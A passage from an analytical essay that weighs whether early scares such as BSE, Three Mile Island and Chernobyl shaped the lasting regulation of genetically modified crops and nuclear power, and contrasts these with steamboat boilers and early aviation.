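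The dates when governments changed position fit less well. The table draws on Seifert, on Vogel and Cadot, and on a minister's written answer in Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament.

| Country | Public controversy | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | From spring 1996, after a mishandled field trial | Banned an approved maize in early 1997 |
| Greece | From early 1997, after a first field trial | Banned a modified rapeseed in 1998; joined the moratorium in June 1999 |
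| France | From early 1997, growing until 1999 | Cleared a modified maize and banned a modified rapeseed in 1998; joined the moratorium in June 1999 |
| Britain | Peak in February 1999 | Stayed favourable and did not support the moratorium |
| Spain | Late and scattered | Allowed large-scale growing from 1998 |

BSE looks more like a background condition than a direct cause of policy. It seems to have made Europeans quicker to react to local events, such as a botched trial or an unlabelled shipment. If BSE had directly determined policy, Britain should have led the campaign for a moratorium, but its government doubted that a moratorium was legal. Austria was the first to resist, over a field trial at home. France took three years to turn against the technology, and in that time two governments of different parties supported it in some form. Nor did BSE always lead to such a reaction, since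 the crisis was Europe-wide and Spain still went ahead with genetically modified crops.

### Whether Europeans disliked the technology already

Stephan (2012), in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*, argues that the scares explain less of Europe's opposition than is usually claimed. Well before the late 1990s, a sizeable majority of Europeans thought agricultural biotechnology was harmful, and 85% of those people wanted stricter regulation. In focus groups, Europeans seldom used the word "risk" and talked more about morality. Stephan also suggests that low trust in regulators may be a result of the opposition rather than its cause, because people who find a technology repugnant may distrust whoever regulates it.

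Other surveys support Stephan on the timing. In 1995, the year before the BSE announcement, 21% of Americans called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 39% of Britons, 57% of Germans and 85% of Swedes. In the late 1990s, the figures for a similar question about food were 14%, 39%, 50% and 65%, in the same order. The wording differed, so small changes mean little, but the gap between Americans and Europeans clearly existed before the crisis. In Britain, the share who saw a serious danger was the same in both surveys, while strong opposition to modified food grew. BSE may have hardened people who already had doubts and made relatively few new opponents.

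The lack of restrictions before 1996 doesn't rule out that Europeans already disliked the technology, because there was almost nothing on sale to object to. The BSE announcement and the first soy shipments both came that year, so the timing alone can't separate the effect of the scare from the effect of the product's arrival. This is probably the most serious weakness in the standard account.

Cultural differences do not easily explain other facts, however. Until about 1984, American regulators were often more cautious than European ones. A 1958 law, for instance, banned any food additive that caused cancer in laboratory animals. A deep cultural difference should not reverse within a decade. Nor were Europeans hostile to biotechnology in general, as Britain's permissive rules on embryo research show. Stephan does give the scares a role, as catalysts that sped up a reaction among people already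 inclined to it.

In Jasanoff's more specific version of the cultural argument, countries differ in what citizens expect from the state before they will believe it. Jasanoff calls these expectations a country's *civic epistemology*. Americans expect rival experts to challenge each other in public, and tend to accept science that survives the challenge. Britons rely more on trusted individuals and on evidence that ordinary people can see for themselves. Germans expect an official committee to include every relevant point of view.

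This helps explain why BSE did so much damage in Britain, where the system depended heavily on the credibility of a few experts. The government later set up a Food Standards Agency, conducted farm-scale trials and held a national debate on modified crops, partly to restore that credibility. But British officials had been warier than American ones before BSE became widely known, so the crisis added to an existing caution. Jasanoff's theory, however, is easier to apply to a known outcome than to use for prediction. For example, someone who knew only that Germans value inclusive committees could not easily have predicted whether Germany would accept modified maize.

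### Farmers, Green parties and voting rules

Europe's farmers gained little from keeping imports out, because Europe grew most of its own maize and very little soy. Livestock farmers also risked paying more for feed. American officials suspected that Europe was protecting its farmers, and the American share of Europe's maize imports did fall from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999. But Vogel and Cadot point out that French policy at first favoured selling modified maize over growing it, the reverse of what a protectionist would want. The main French farmers' union and the seed industry cautiously supported the technology throughout.

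Large European biotechnology companies such as Syngenta and Bayer also lost a market at home. Stephan finds that most farmers turned against modified crops only after consumers had, so farm protection did not start the restrictions, though it may have helped to keep them. A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. European politicians could ignore the cost more easily because the best-known losers were American, and Europe already struggled with farm surpluses, so it had little need for higher yields.

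Party politics affected the details, but the party in power was a poor predictor of what France did, at least before 1999. In early 1997 a conservative government stopped farmers from planting modified maize. A year later its successor, a coalition of Socialists and Greens, cleared the crop, though the Greens protested that this broke a campaign agreement. Green parties had opposed the technology for years, and in June 1999 a Green environment minister represented France in calling for the moratorium.

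The EU's decision rules much better explain how opposition in some countries became policy for all of them. A government with frightened voters could ban a crop at home, object to new applications and join other governments in blocking a majority. An American state had no comparable power over the federal agencies. McManigal adds that the American system was complete and working when the first modified foods arrived, whereas Europe's was still unfinished and therefore more vulnerable to a shock such as BSE.

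But most of these rules dated from 1990 and had allowed 18 authorisations, so they cannot explain why approvals stopped in 1998. The Commission could also have pushed approvals through when governments failed to agree, as it had with the Novartis maize in 1996 and would again after 2004. It held back in between, which suggests that public opposition had made this power too politically damaging to use.

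### A wider turn to caution

The political scientist David Vogel sees genetically modified crops as one example of a larger reversal in regulation. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, American rules on health and the environment were usually stricter than European ones, but after that European rules were often stricter. For instance, Europe banned growth hormones in beef in the late 1980s, while the United States allowed them. Vogel attributes the change to public concern spreading from countries such as Germany and Denmark to Britain and France, to the growing role of the EU, and to a series of regulatory failures that included contaminated blood, asbestos and BSE.

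The timing favours Vogel's account over any that begins in 1996, because the hormone ban and the directive on modified organisms both came years before the BSE announcement. On this view, BSE accelerated a trend that was already well under way. The scares are still part of the explanation, since regulatory failures are one of Vogel's three causes, but they mattered because they accumulated over a decade, and no single scare had to be decisive.

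Stephan reports that Vogel has also claimed Americans would have been less permissive if modified crops had appeared in the 1970s, when they trusted companies less. This can't be tested, but it is plausible, because the United States readily restricted other products at the time. If so, the effect of an early incident depends mainly on the level of public trust when it happens, and a technology's fate depends partly on when it goes on sale.

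### StarLink: an incident with the technology itself

In 2000 the United States had an incident involving a genetically modified crop. Regulators had approved StarLink, a maize from the company Aventis, only as animal feed because they could not rule out that people might be allergic to its insecticide protein. It turned up in taco shells, and food companies had to recall products. Aventis and its regulators had failed to keep a crop out of human food when it was not approved for that use. This failure is more relevant to modified crops than BSE, which did not involve them.

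The permissive American system survived. Stephan writes that StarLink opened a debate about keeping modified and conventional crops apart, but did not hold the public's attention for long. Nor did studies in 1999 and 2001 that appeared to show that modified maize harmed monarch butterflies. Jasanoff notes that several contamination episodes cost farmers, food producers and the government enormous sums and eventually led to stricter controls, but did not change the basic approach. Greenpeace and other groups had tried since 1999 to repeat their European success in America, but failed.

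American rules stayed permissive after StarLink, perhaps because Americans still trusted their food regulators. But StarLink also differed from BSE in several other ways. BSE killed people, while StarLink had no confirmed victims. By 2000 more than half of American soybeans were already modified, so a ban would have hit an established industry. Stephan also stresses that a few large supermarket chains dominated European retailing and feared a boycott, while the American food trade was more dispersed and could better withstand pressure from consumers. The comparison shows that a public failure of the technology itself is not enough to overturn permissive rules, but we can't tell from it which of these differences protected them.

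### The three tests of lock-in

Whether the law would have been different without the scares depends on which law one means. The requirement for special approval dates from 1990, so the food crisis of 1996 cannot have produced it. Some labelling was probably coming too, since the Commission had proposed a regulation on novel foods in 1992 that included labels in some cases, and several governments had pressed for more. Japan is another reason to doubt how much the scares mattered. Tiberghien and Papic describe how it followed a path similar to Europe's until 2001, adopting strict safety and labelling rules under public pressure. It found its first case of BSE only in September of that year. However, Japan had been through its own scandal over contaminated blood, so the comparison is imperfect.

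The scares more plausibly explain the moratorium and the severity of the 2003 rules. Both came after a sharp change of direction, and governments said at the time that they were trying to restore confidence. Without the scares, Europe would probably have had a slow approval system with some labelling, rather than years without approvals. This is a judgement, since no country closely resembles what Europe would have been without BSE.

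Europe's law on genetically modified crops has outlasted the evidence behind it, in so far as there was any, but not the fear. In 2010 a review by the European Commission's own research department concluded that genetically modified organisms are not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants. Yet the share of Europeans with a positive view of genetically modified food fell from 27% in 2005 to 23% in 2010. The fear may be mistaken, but most voters still support the law.

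There may still be hysteresis in public opinion rather than in the law. A temporary crisis over beef could have left Europeans with a lasting dislike of modified food, which their lack of experience with it then helped to preserve. Or, if Stephan is right, most of the dislike already existed and the scares only gave it force. The 1995 survey figures give considerable support to the second explanation.

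*Does something identifiable hold the law in place?* This test is the easiest to pass. Patterson and Josling found that European rules on biotechnology were difficult to revise, while American agencies had revised theirs many times. The retailers had committed to supplies free of modified ingredients. Governments also defended their national bans. In June 2005 the Commission asked ministers to end restrictions in five countries on eight authorised products, and they refused by a qualified majority. Times Higher Education's *Council's refusal to lift national restrictions casts doubt over GMO rules* (2005) reports that this was the first such vote against the Commission on modified organisms.

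That vote suggests that deadlock alone does not explain why the restrictions lasted. When governments merely fail to agree on a new crop, the Commission can approve it, and after 2004 it did so repeatedly for imports. It was much more reluctant to let farmers plant modified crops, and by 2012 only two varieties had approval for cultivation. The restrictions on growing lasted because many governments wanted them and the Commission did not want to override those governments. In that respect, politicians seem to have kept choosing the European law, for voters who had not changed their minds, rather than simply inheriting it from the 1990s.

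## The view that accidents speed up changes already under way: nuclear power

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 is the best case for the view that accidents mostly speed up changes already under way. Many people date the decline of American nuclear power to it, but by then utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, and regulators had been growing stricter for most of a decade. Chernobyl, seven years later, is harder to judge, partly because the answer depends on whether one counts the reactors utilities ordered or the ones they finished.

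### The accident

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at one of Three Mile Island's two reactors and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radiation, but officials contradicted one another for days and many thousands of people left the area.

Twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident, cinemas began showing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller in which an engineer dies trying to expose unsafe conditions at a reactor. Walker (2004), the federal nuclear regulator's historian, writes in *Three Mile Island* that a growing number of Americans already found such a plot plausible.

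### Stricter rules before the accident

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Most of the public was favourable at first. In a 1960 telephone survey, 64% of Americans responded favourably to the idea of making electricity from atomic power, and 6% unfavourably. Walker traces the later fear of radiation to a scientific dispute over fallout from nuclear bomb tests in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Environmentalists then criticised nuclear plants for their radiation and for the waste heat they put into rivers and lakes. Manufacturers were also selling reactors of up to 1,100 megawatts when nobody had run one larger than about 200, which raised new worries about a meltdown.

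Someone who thinks early scares shape a technology's long-run regulation could say that nuclear power's early incident was fallout, which came from a related technology, much as BSE did for modified soybeans. But fallout had been in the news for years by the 1960 survey, so if it turned Americans against power plants, it did so slowly.

The first big legal change came in July 1971, when a federal appeals court agreed with opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the AEC was not complying with the new National Environmental Policy Act. The AEC could no longer rely on reports from the utility or other agencies. It had to write its own environmental impact statement for each plant, covering every kind of environmental harm, not only radiation. Reactor licensing stopped for about eighteen months, and opponents gained new grounds for contesting a licence. The AEC did not appeal further,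 and its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the agency would be a referee and would not fight the industry's battles.

In January 1972 the AEC began hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to stop the core from melting if the normal cooling fails. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had questioned whether the systems would work. The hearings lasted eighteen months and produced about 20,000 pages of testimony. Critics accused the AEC of suppressing doubts among its own engineers. The AEC eventually adopted new criteria and applied them even to reactors that already had licences, which was rare for a major requirement.

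Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974, and a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety the following January. The split was only partly a victory for the critics. President Nixon had proposed it mainly to reorganise energy research, and many in the industry supported it because they hoped for faster licensing. Nearly all of the NRC's staff came from the AEC.

None of these changes was a response to a reactor accident. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) measured their effect on licensing. The average construction permit review took 14 months for permits the AEC issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling, 40 months for applications pending at the time, and 33 months for later applications. For operating licences, the average rose from 21 months before the ruling to 46 months for pending applications.

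The ruling probably lengthened reviews by less than the difference between the averages. Benson notes that reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s. The grouping also distorts the comparison, because slow applications are more likely than quick ones to be pending on any given day. The 33-month average for later applications avoids most of that distortion but is still more than double the original figure.

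By other measures, too, the turning point came well before 1979. Regulatory staff issued the most new guides to the design and construction rules in 1973, with 36, and made the most revisions in 1978. The pace slowed from 1979, perhaps because the accident took up staff time or because there were few new applications. Benson describes an earlier study by Cohen, which found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Even so, reviews took about eleven months longer when someone had objected on grounds of accident safety. Cohen attributed the delays mainly to regulators' uncertainty about safety rather than to obstruction. This fits Benson's finding that reactors with slower licensing later reported fewer minor incidents.

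### Orders collapsed before the accident too

The boom in reactor orders began in 1963, when General Electric agreed to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. The company expected to lose money but hoped to attract other customers. Westinghouse responded with similar contracts, and utilities rushed to buy. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts.

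The table adds up yearly figures from the US government's Energy Information Administration, published in its *Annual Energy Review 2003*. "Operable" means a reactor had a full-power licence.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Operable at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 88 | 0 | 59 | 20 |
| 1971–74 | 129 | 16 | 49 | 55 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 46 | 70 |
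| 1979–85 | 0 | 62 | 2 | 96 |
| 1986–90 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 112 |

Utilities ordered about 32 reactors a year from 1971 to 1974 and about three a year from 1975 to 1978, so nine-tenths of the fall in orders came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, according to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011).

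The immediate cause of the collapse was the oil embargo of 1973, which the industry had expected to help it. Utilities had to pay more for fuel, and inflation made borrowing more expensive. Customers also used less electricity than forecasters had expected. Demand had grown by about 7% a year since 1960, but by the late 1970s it was growing by only about 3%. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand, and by 1975 they had 35% more. Nuclear projects were hit harder than coal projects because utilities must pay more of a nuclear plant's cost before it produces any electricity. In the second half of 1974 alone, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects, according to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

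Official forecasts also fell. In early 1973 the AEC expected the country to have more than 1,000 reactors by 2000. By 1978 the Department of Energy expected 500 at most and perhaps only 200, and *Business Week* thought the industry might collapse within ten years.

The American fleet went on growing after Three Mile Island, from 69 operable reactors at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the fleet's growth, but they start from the goal of 1,000 reactors, which the government had given up on before the accident.

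Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, so it cannot have caused them. They accept that safety fears made the public less willing to accept new plants, but think the industry already had serious economic problems. In their longer 2011 article, they add that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

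Stricter rules raised costs, but nobody has convincingly separated their share of the industry's trouble from that of weak demand and expensive borrowing. The split matters less for whether accidents set nuclear power's path, since both the stricter rules and the economic problems were well advanced by 1979.

### What Three Mile Island changed

The accident did affect reactors that were already under construction. The NRC paused licensing until February 1980 while it reviewed its rules, and utilities then had to alter half-built plants. Koomey and Hultman found that the quickest projects begun between 1966 and 1972 took around five years. The minimum construction time rose for reactors begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974 and then declined. One would expect this pattern if new rules had reached those reactors when they were too far along to redesign cheaply. But interest rates also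 reached about 20% at the start of the 1980s, and utilities with surplus capacity had little reason to hurry.

The cancellations are similarly hard to interpret. Utilities cancelled about nine reactors a year from 1975 to 1978 and about nine a year from 1979 to 1985, so there was no visible jump after the accident. But fewer unfinished reactors were left each year, so each one was more likely to be cancelled. At the end of 1978 utilities had 125 reactors on order without a full-power licence, and over the next seven years they cancelled 62 of them, about half. Three Mile Island probably accounts for some of those cancellations, but it's hard to believe it accounts for most of them, given how high interest rates were at the time.

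The accident's clearest lasting effect was on emergency planning. Federal rules now required a workable plan for protecting people around each plant, and some state governments found they could obstruct a plant by refusing to help write one. New York State and Suffolk County fought the Shoreham reactor on Long Island for years, arguing that people could not evacuate the island in time. The owner obtained a full-power licence in April 1989, a decade after the accident, but shut the reactor down two months later and never restarted it.

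The share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979, according to polls by CBS News and *The New York Times*. The polls were almost two years apart, so some of the fall may have come before the accident. Koomey and Hultman think the accident did lasting damage to the industry's credibility, separate from the effect of the new safety rules, because the industry had assured people that such an accident could not happen.

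The best reply to the claim that the accident hardly mattered may be that reactor orders might have recovered in the 1980s if the public had still trusted the industry. Orders had slumped before, from 29 in 1967 to nine in 1969, and then recovered to a record 42 in 1973. If they would have recovered again, the accident's main effect was to make a temporary slump permanent, an example of hysteresis.

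A recovery was possible, but the conditions for it were poor. Utilities had 30–41% spare capacity until at least 1984. A 1978 law had also opened the electricity market to independent generators, so a utility that needed more power no longer had to build a plant. The NRC issued the last construction permits under the old licensing system in 1979, and the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* records no licence to build a new reactor in the three decades that followed. An accident that frightened people for a few years seems a weak explanation for such a long gap, unless something else was also discouraging utilities.

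The Three Mile Island accident can explain at most about a tenth of the fall in American reactor orders from their early-1970s level, plus any recovery it prevented. It caused between none and half of the cancellations, and probably much closer to none.

### The case that Chernobyl changed the path

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, argue that the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 did far more than speed up changes already under way. They studied the 34 countries in their data that have built a nuclear plant, comparing how fast the number of operating reactors grew before and after the accident.

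In the simplest comparison, growth fell by 0.3 reactors per country per year. It fell by 0.7 in the fifteen countries that were democracies in 1985 and did not fall in the other nineteen. Adjusting for national income or for each country's long-run trend puts the fall at 1.0 to 1.2 reactors a year in the democracies and about 0.3 elsewhere.

They suspect that fossil-fuel companies used the public's fear to hold back a competitor. To test this in the United States, they compared how each member of Congress voted on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014 at times when fossil-fuel companies had donated more or less to that member. Larger donations went with fewer pro-nuclear votes only after Chernobyl, mainly when the vote was close.

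Fossil-fuel companies also increased their political donations by about 40%, relative to other firms, in the 1986 election cycle. This estimate is imprecise, and the increase seems to have come from more companies donating rather than from larger donations. Newspapers that had relied more on fossil-fuel advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles after it, although the companies did not buy more advertisements.

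In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament (MPs). Before Chernobyl, these MPs criticised nuclear power about as often as other MPs did. Afterwards, each made about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month, relative to the change among other MPs. The average MP made 0.02 a month. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. The mining-sponsored MPs did not start talking more about hospitals or clean water, so a general concern for public safety is an unlikely explanation.

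The timing weakens the British evidence, because the increase in speeches against nuclear power began only in 1987 and was concentrated in the run-up to a general election. The miners had lost a long strike in 1985 against a government that saw nuclear power as a way to rely less on coal, so their MPs had good reason to attack nuclear power even without an accident. Parliament also rarely voted on nuclear questions, so the speeches cannot show that the unions changed policy.

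Still, the two cases together are decent evidence that an accident can give an industry's rivals a chance to influence policy. This mechanism differs from the one in Swinnen and Vandemoortele's model, in which producers defend a ban because they have adapted to it. Coal companies, which had nothing to adapt to, had opposed nuclear power since the 1950s, and Chernobyl made politicians more willing to listen to them.

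The study is unfinished, and Makarin, in *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress*, promises a major revision. Qian's 2023 abstract, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies and found that the slowdown was larger in countries with large fossil-fuel reserves. A later abstract, in the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025), adds evidence from the Soviet Union and China and reports that democracies had more news coverage of the disaster.

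### Reactors finished and reactors ordered

The study's main weakness is that it counts operating reactors. A reactor that opened in 1986 usually reflected a decision made more than ten years earlier, so the number of openings that year is a poor guide to what utilities were deciding at the time.

The American fleet grew from 69 reactors at the end of 1979 to 101 at the end of 1986, and it levelled off soon afterwards. Utilities had ordered all of those reactors by 1973, so the fleet had to stop growing once they had finished or cancelled what was on order, with or without the Chernobyl accident. The study's charts can easily give the impression that Three Mile Island had very little effect on construction and that Chernobyl ended it in the United States, and Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) draws that conclusion from them.

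The number of reactors on order also limits how much effect Chernobyl could have had. At the end of 1985, by the Energy Information Administration's figures, American utilities had 35 reactors on order that did not yet have a full-power licence. Of these, 23 later received one, utilities cancelled nine, and three were still unfinished in 2003. Chernobyl could therefore have stopped at most twelve of the reactors then on order. By extending the earlier trend, Makarin and colleagues estimate that the United States lost 173. Almost all of those would have to be reactors that nobody had ordered, and American utilities had placed no orders since 1978.

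Their worldwide estimate of 389 missing reactors rests on a similar step. They multiply the yearly fall of 0.301 reactors by 34 countries and 38 years, which assumes that the earlier rate of growth would otherwise have continued until 2024. (They use this figure to estimate years of life lost to air pollution, and they warn against taking the result literally.)

Counting operating reactors has some use, because governments can delay a plant that is nearly ready, which immediately reduces the number of openings. Other countries may also have had more reactors on order than the United States in 1986. But a comparison of the years before and after 1986 also includes the effects of everything else that changed at about that time, such as the collapse in the price of oil. The contrast between democracies and other countries is harder to attribute to other causes, though the democracies were also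 richer and already had most of the world's reactors, so they may have needed fewer new ones.

Chernobyl's share of the slowdown was small in the United States, but its share worldwide could be anywhere from modest to large. Collecting yearly orders and cancellations for all 34 countries would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### The same accidents in other countries

Chernobyl had its most direct effect in Italy. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed its existing plants and prohibited new ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that the accident "fundamentally delegitimized nuclear energy as a political option" there. But Italy's programme was already in trouble. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) describes how local politicians resisted plants in their own areas even when their parties supported nuclear power nationally.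 Of four power stations on order in the early 1980s, only one had a realistic chance of completion. Without Chernobyl, Italy would probably still have built few new reactors, but it would have had much less reason to close its existing ones.

Sweden reacted most strongly to Three Mile Island. Nuclear power had been a major issue in its 1976 election, and disagreement over it had brought down the government in 1978. Within days of the American accident, the Social Democrats dropped their resistance to a referendum. When Swedes voted in March 1980, all three options on the ballot would eventually end nuclear power, and parliament then set 2010 as the deadline. But the winning option also let the utilities finish the reactors they were building, so the number of reactors doubled from six to twelve by 1985, and none closed under the policy until 1999. Sweden is therefore one of the countries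 where Three Mile Island changed the law most, even though the accident had almost no visible effect on the number of reactors for twenty years.

West Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement by the mid-1970s, when protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl helped such movements succeed in Germany and Switzerland. The Social Democrats adopted a policy of phasing out nuclear power a few months after Chernobyl, but they were in opposition, and the conservative government went on opening reactors until 1989. The phase-out became law only in 2002, sixteen years after Chernobyl, under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. Chernobyl seems to have mattered by committing one large party to a policy that it could enact once it was in government.

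France decided on a large nuclear programme in 1974, in response to the oil crisis, and neither accident stopped it. The country had 43 reactors in 1985 and 58 by the end of the century. This growth partly reflects earlier decisions, since the state utility had ordered most of these reactors before Chernobyl. New orders slowed in the 1980s, partly because France had more capacity than it needed. But although the French read about the same disaster as the Italians, their government did not close plants or abandon the programme.

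Public opinion alone does not explain these differences. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22% after Chernobyl, and the share with a negative view rose from 32% to 44%. Yet Finland became one of the few countries in western Europe to start building a new reactor in the following decades.

The meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011 had equally uneven effects. Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some. Germany's government, which had extended the lives of its reactors only months before, closed eight of the seventeen and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest, largely restoring the policy of 2002. Italians voted heavily against a plan to return to nuclear power. Britain and France kept their programmes, and in February 2012 American regulators approved two new reactors in Georgia, the first such approval in more than thirty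 years.

American support for nuclear energy also held up fairly well in the year after Fukushima. In Gallup polls, it was 62% in 2010 and 57% in March 2012, a year after the accident, before falling to 44% in 2016. Makarin and colleagues treat the drop from 2010 to 2016 as an effect of Fukushima, but most of it came after March 2012 and probably had other causes.

Outside Japan, Germany and Italy reacted most sharply to the Fukushima accident. Both had already voted or legislated against nuclear power, and politicians had recently tried to undo those decisions. The accident revived the earlier decisions, but it had far less effect in countries where no such decision existed and no large party wanted one.

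## The view that institutions decide: technologies that recovered from early disasters

The countries that turned hardest against nuclear power after Fukushima already had an earlier decision against it that they could revive. The third view of early incidents is that what follows an accident depends mostly on what a country already has in place, including who investigates, who gains from the technology and what the law lets officials do. An agency that can suspend one operator has less need of a ban, and an industry that expects to gain from safety rules may help to write them.

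The usual evidence for this view is a set of technologies that thrived despite causing well-publicized deaths early on. Four of the best-known cases are American: riverboats, airliners, medicines and gene therapy.

### Steam boilers on riverboats

Steamboats opened up the Mississippi and Ohio rivers in the early nineteenth century, and their boilers often burst, usually at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the engine, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the crew kept the fire burning for a quick departure. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened until the boiler burst. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) note in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that boatmen knew low water was dangerous but did not know why.

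Congress was slow to respond to steamboat explosions. The *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, but the bill that followed got out of committee and lapsed because Congress was busy with other things. After the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. The institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen, and showed that a boiler could burst violently without a sudden rise in pressure. The institute published its report in 1836 and included a draft law.

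In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill, and it became law in July. Mashaw (2008) explains in *Administration and "The Democracy"* why the act failed. Federal judges appointed the inspectors but often knew little about the candidates. Owners paid an inspector $5 to certify a boiler and could shop around for a lenient inspector at the ports along their route. The act did not define a safe boiler. It relied mainly on punishment after the event, including manslaughter charges for negligent crews. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and in six of those nine the defendant later escaped some or all of the penalty.

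Congress replaced this system in August 1852, after another run of disasters. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, says that seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. That number may be too high. The figures in Langlois and colleagues imply 238 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, though they exclude other waters.

The new inspectors received a salary instead of fees. Every year they had to test each boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which would make a weak boiler leak instead of explode. They also licensed pilots and engineers, and could revoke those licences. Nine supervising inspectors each heard appeals against local inspectors' decisions in their own district, and they met as a board to write rules. In one of the first disciplinary cases, in March 1853, inspectors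 at Cincinnati briefly suspended pilots who had collided in fog after failing to sound their bells and whistles often enough.

The inspectors reported that 1,571 people had died in the five years before the act and 315 in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the first number came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated. In the late 1850s, their counts were nearly double the inspectors'. If the first number were halved, deaths would still have fallen by about 60%.

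The figures for explosions alone are better. The table adds up Langlois and colleagues' yearly estimates for passengers and crew on the western rivers.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–37 | 45 | 437 | 220 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 316 | 81 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 899 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 18 | 346 | 42 |

The death rate fell by more than 60% around the time of the 1838 act too, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make that act look effective. Langlois and colleagues found that it had no detectable effect once they allowed for the existing trend towards safer boilers. Under the 1852 act, explosions per mile were about 65% lower, even after they adjusted for the trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were.

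Some of this improvement would have come anyway. By their projection, explosions per mile in 1853 were 77% below what they would have been without the act, but by 1860 the gap had shrunk to 42%. Shortly before the act passed, owners had also begun to install pumps that worked while the boat was docked. But boats were carrying more people, and each explosion killed more of them. The death rate was higher in 1848–52 than a decade earlier, so it is hard to argue that the problem was going away without the act.

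People at the time disagreed about the results. An engineer who had campaigned for the act wrote in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the act's first seven months. But the magazine complained in *Steamboat Accidents* that a great number of accidents had happened since the law took effect.

Despite the scares, travel on the western rivers more than tripled between 1838 and 1852, and grew by another third by 1860. Railways later took most of the traffic, for reasons that had little to do with boiler safety. The inspection system lasted into the twentieth century, but it had serious failures. The worst was in 1865, when the *Sultana*, an overloaded boat with a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed more than a thousand people. Congress responded in 1871 by putting the inspectors under central control and widening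 their powers.

Legal tools explain much of the difference between 1838 and 1852. The country, the technology and the danger were the same, and scientists had already published most of the technical rules in 1836. In 1852, salaried inspectors gained the power to keep a boat off the river. Eastern owners tended to oppose the bill, but many western owners wanted the government to take over the cost of inspection and to license engineers, who were scarce and often badly trained. Some owners whose boats were exempt later asked for inspections.

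Factory boilers worked on the same principles as steamboat boilers but were regulated much later. Congress had clear authority over navigation, but factories were mostly a matter for the states, and a factory explosion seldom killed as many people at once. Strong rules came only after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in March 1905. The state then set up a five-man board, which published boiler laws in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The society published a national code in 1915, and according to ASME, 49 of the 50 states have since written parts of it into law. Riverboat boilers therefore had federal inspectors half a century before factory boilers had serious rules. This gap is good evidence for the institutional view, although the greater drama of steamboat disasters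 must have played a part.

### Aviation

In the early 1920s anyone in America could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it. The federal government did not license pilots or check aircraft, and crashes were common.

Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. Businesses with a stake in air transport had pressed the government to set safety standards, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the Federal Aviation Administration's profile of the first federal aviation regulator. No single disaster prompted the act. It required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, mark out airways and investigate accidents. The first regulations came out on the last day of 1926, and pilots or owners who failed to apply for a licence in time faced a $500 fine.

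Airlines wanted regulation because passengers could not judge safety. A careful airline had no easy way to prove that its pilots were competent, and a crash by a careless airline frightened every airline's customers. According to the FAA (2012), industry leaders believed that aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential without federal action. They also wanted the government to pay for beacons and airways. Airlines sought further federal action in the 1930s, when three agencies with overlapping powers regulated them. According to EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*, the airlines, rather than the government, initiated the law that replaced this arrangement.

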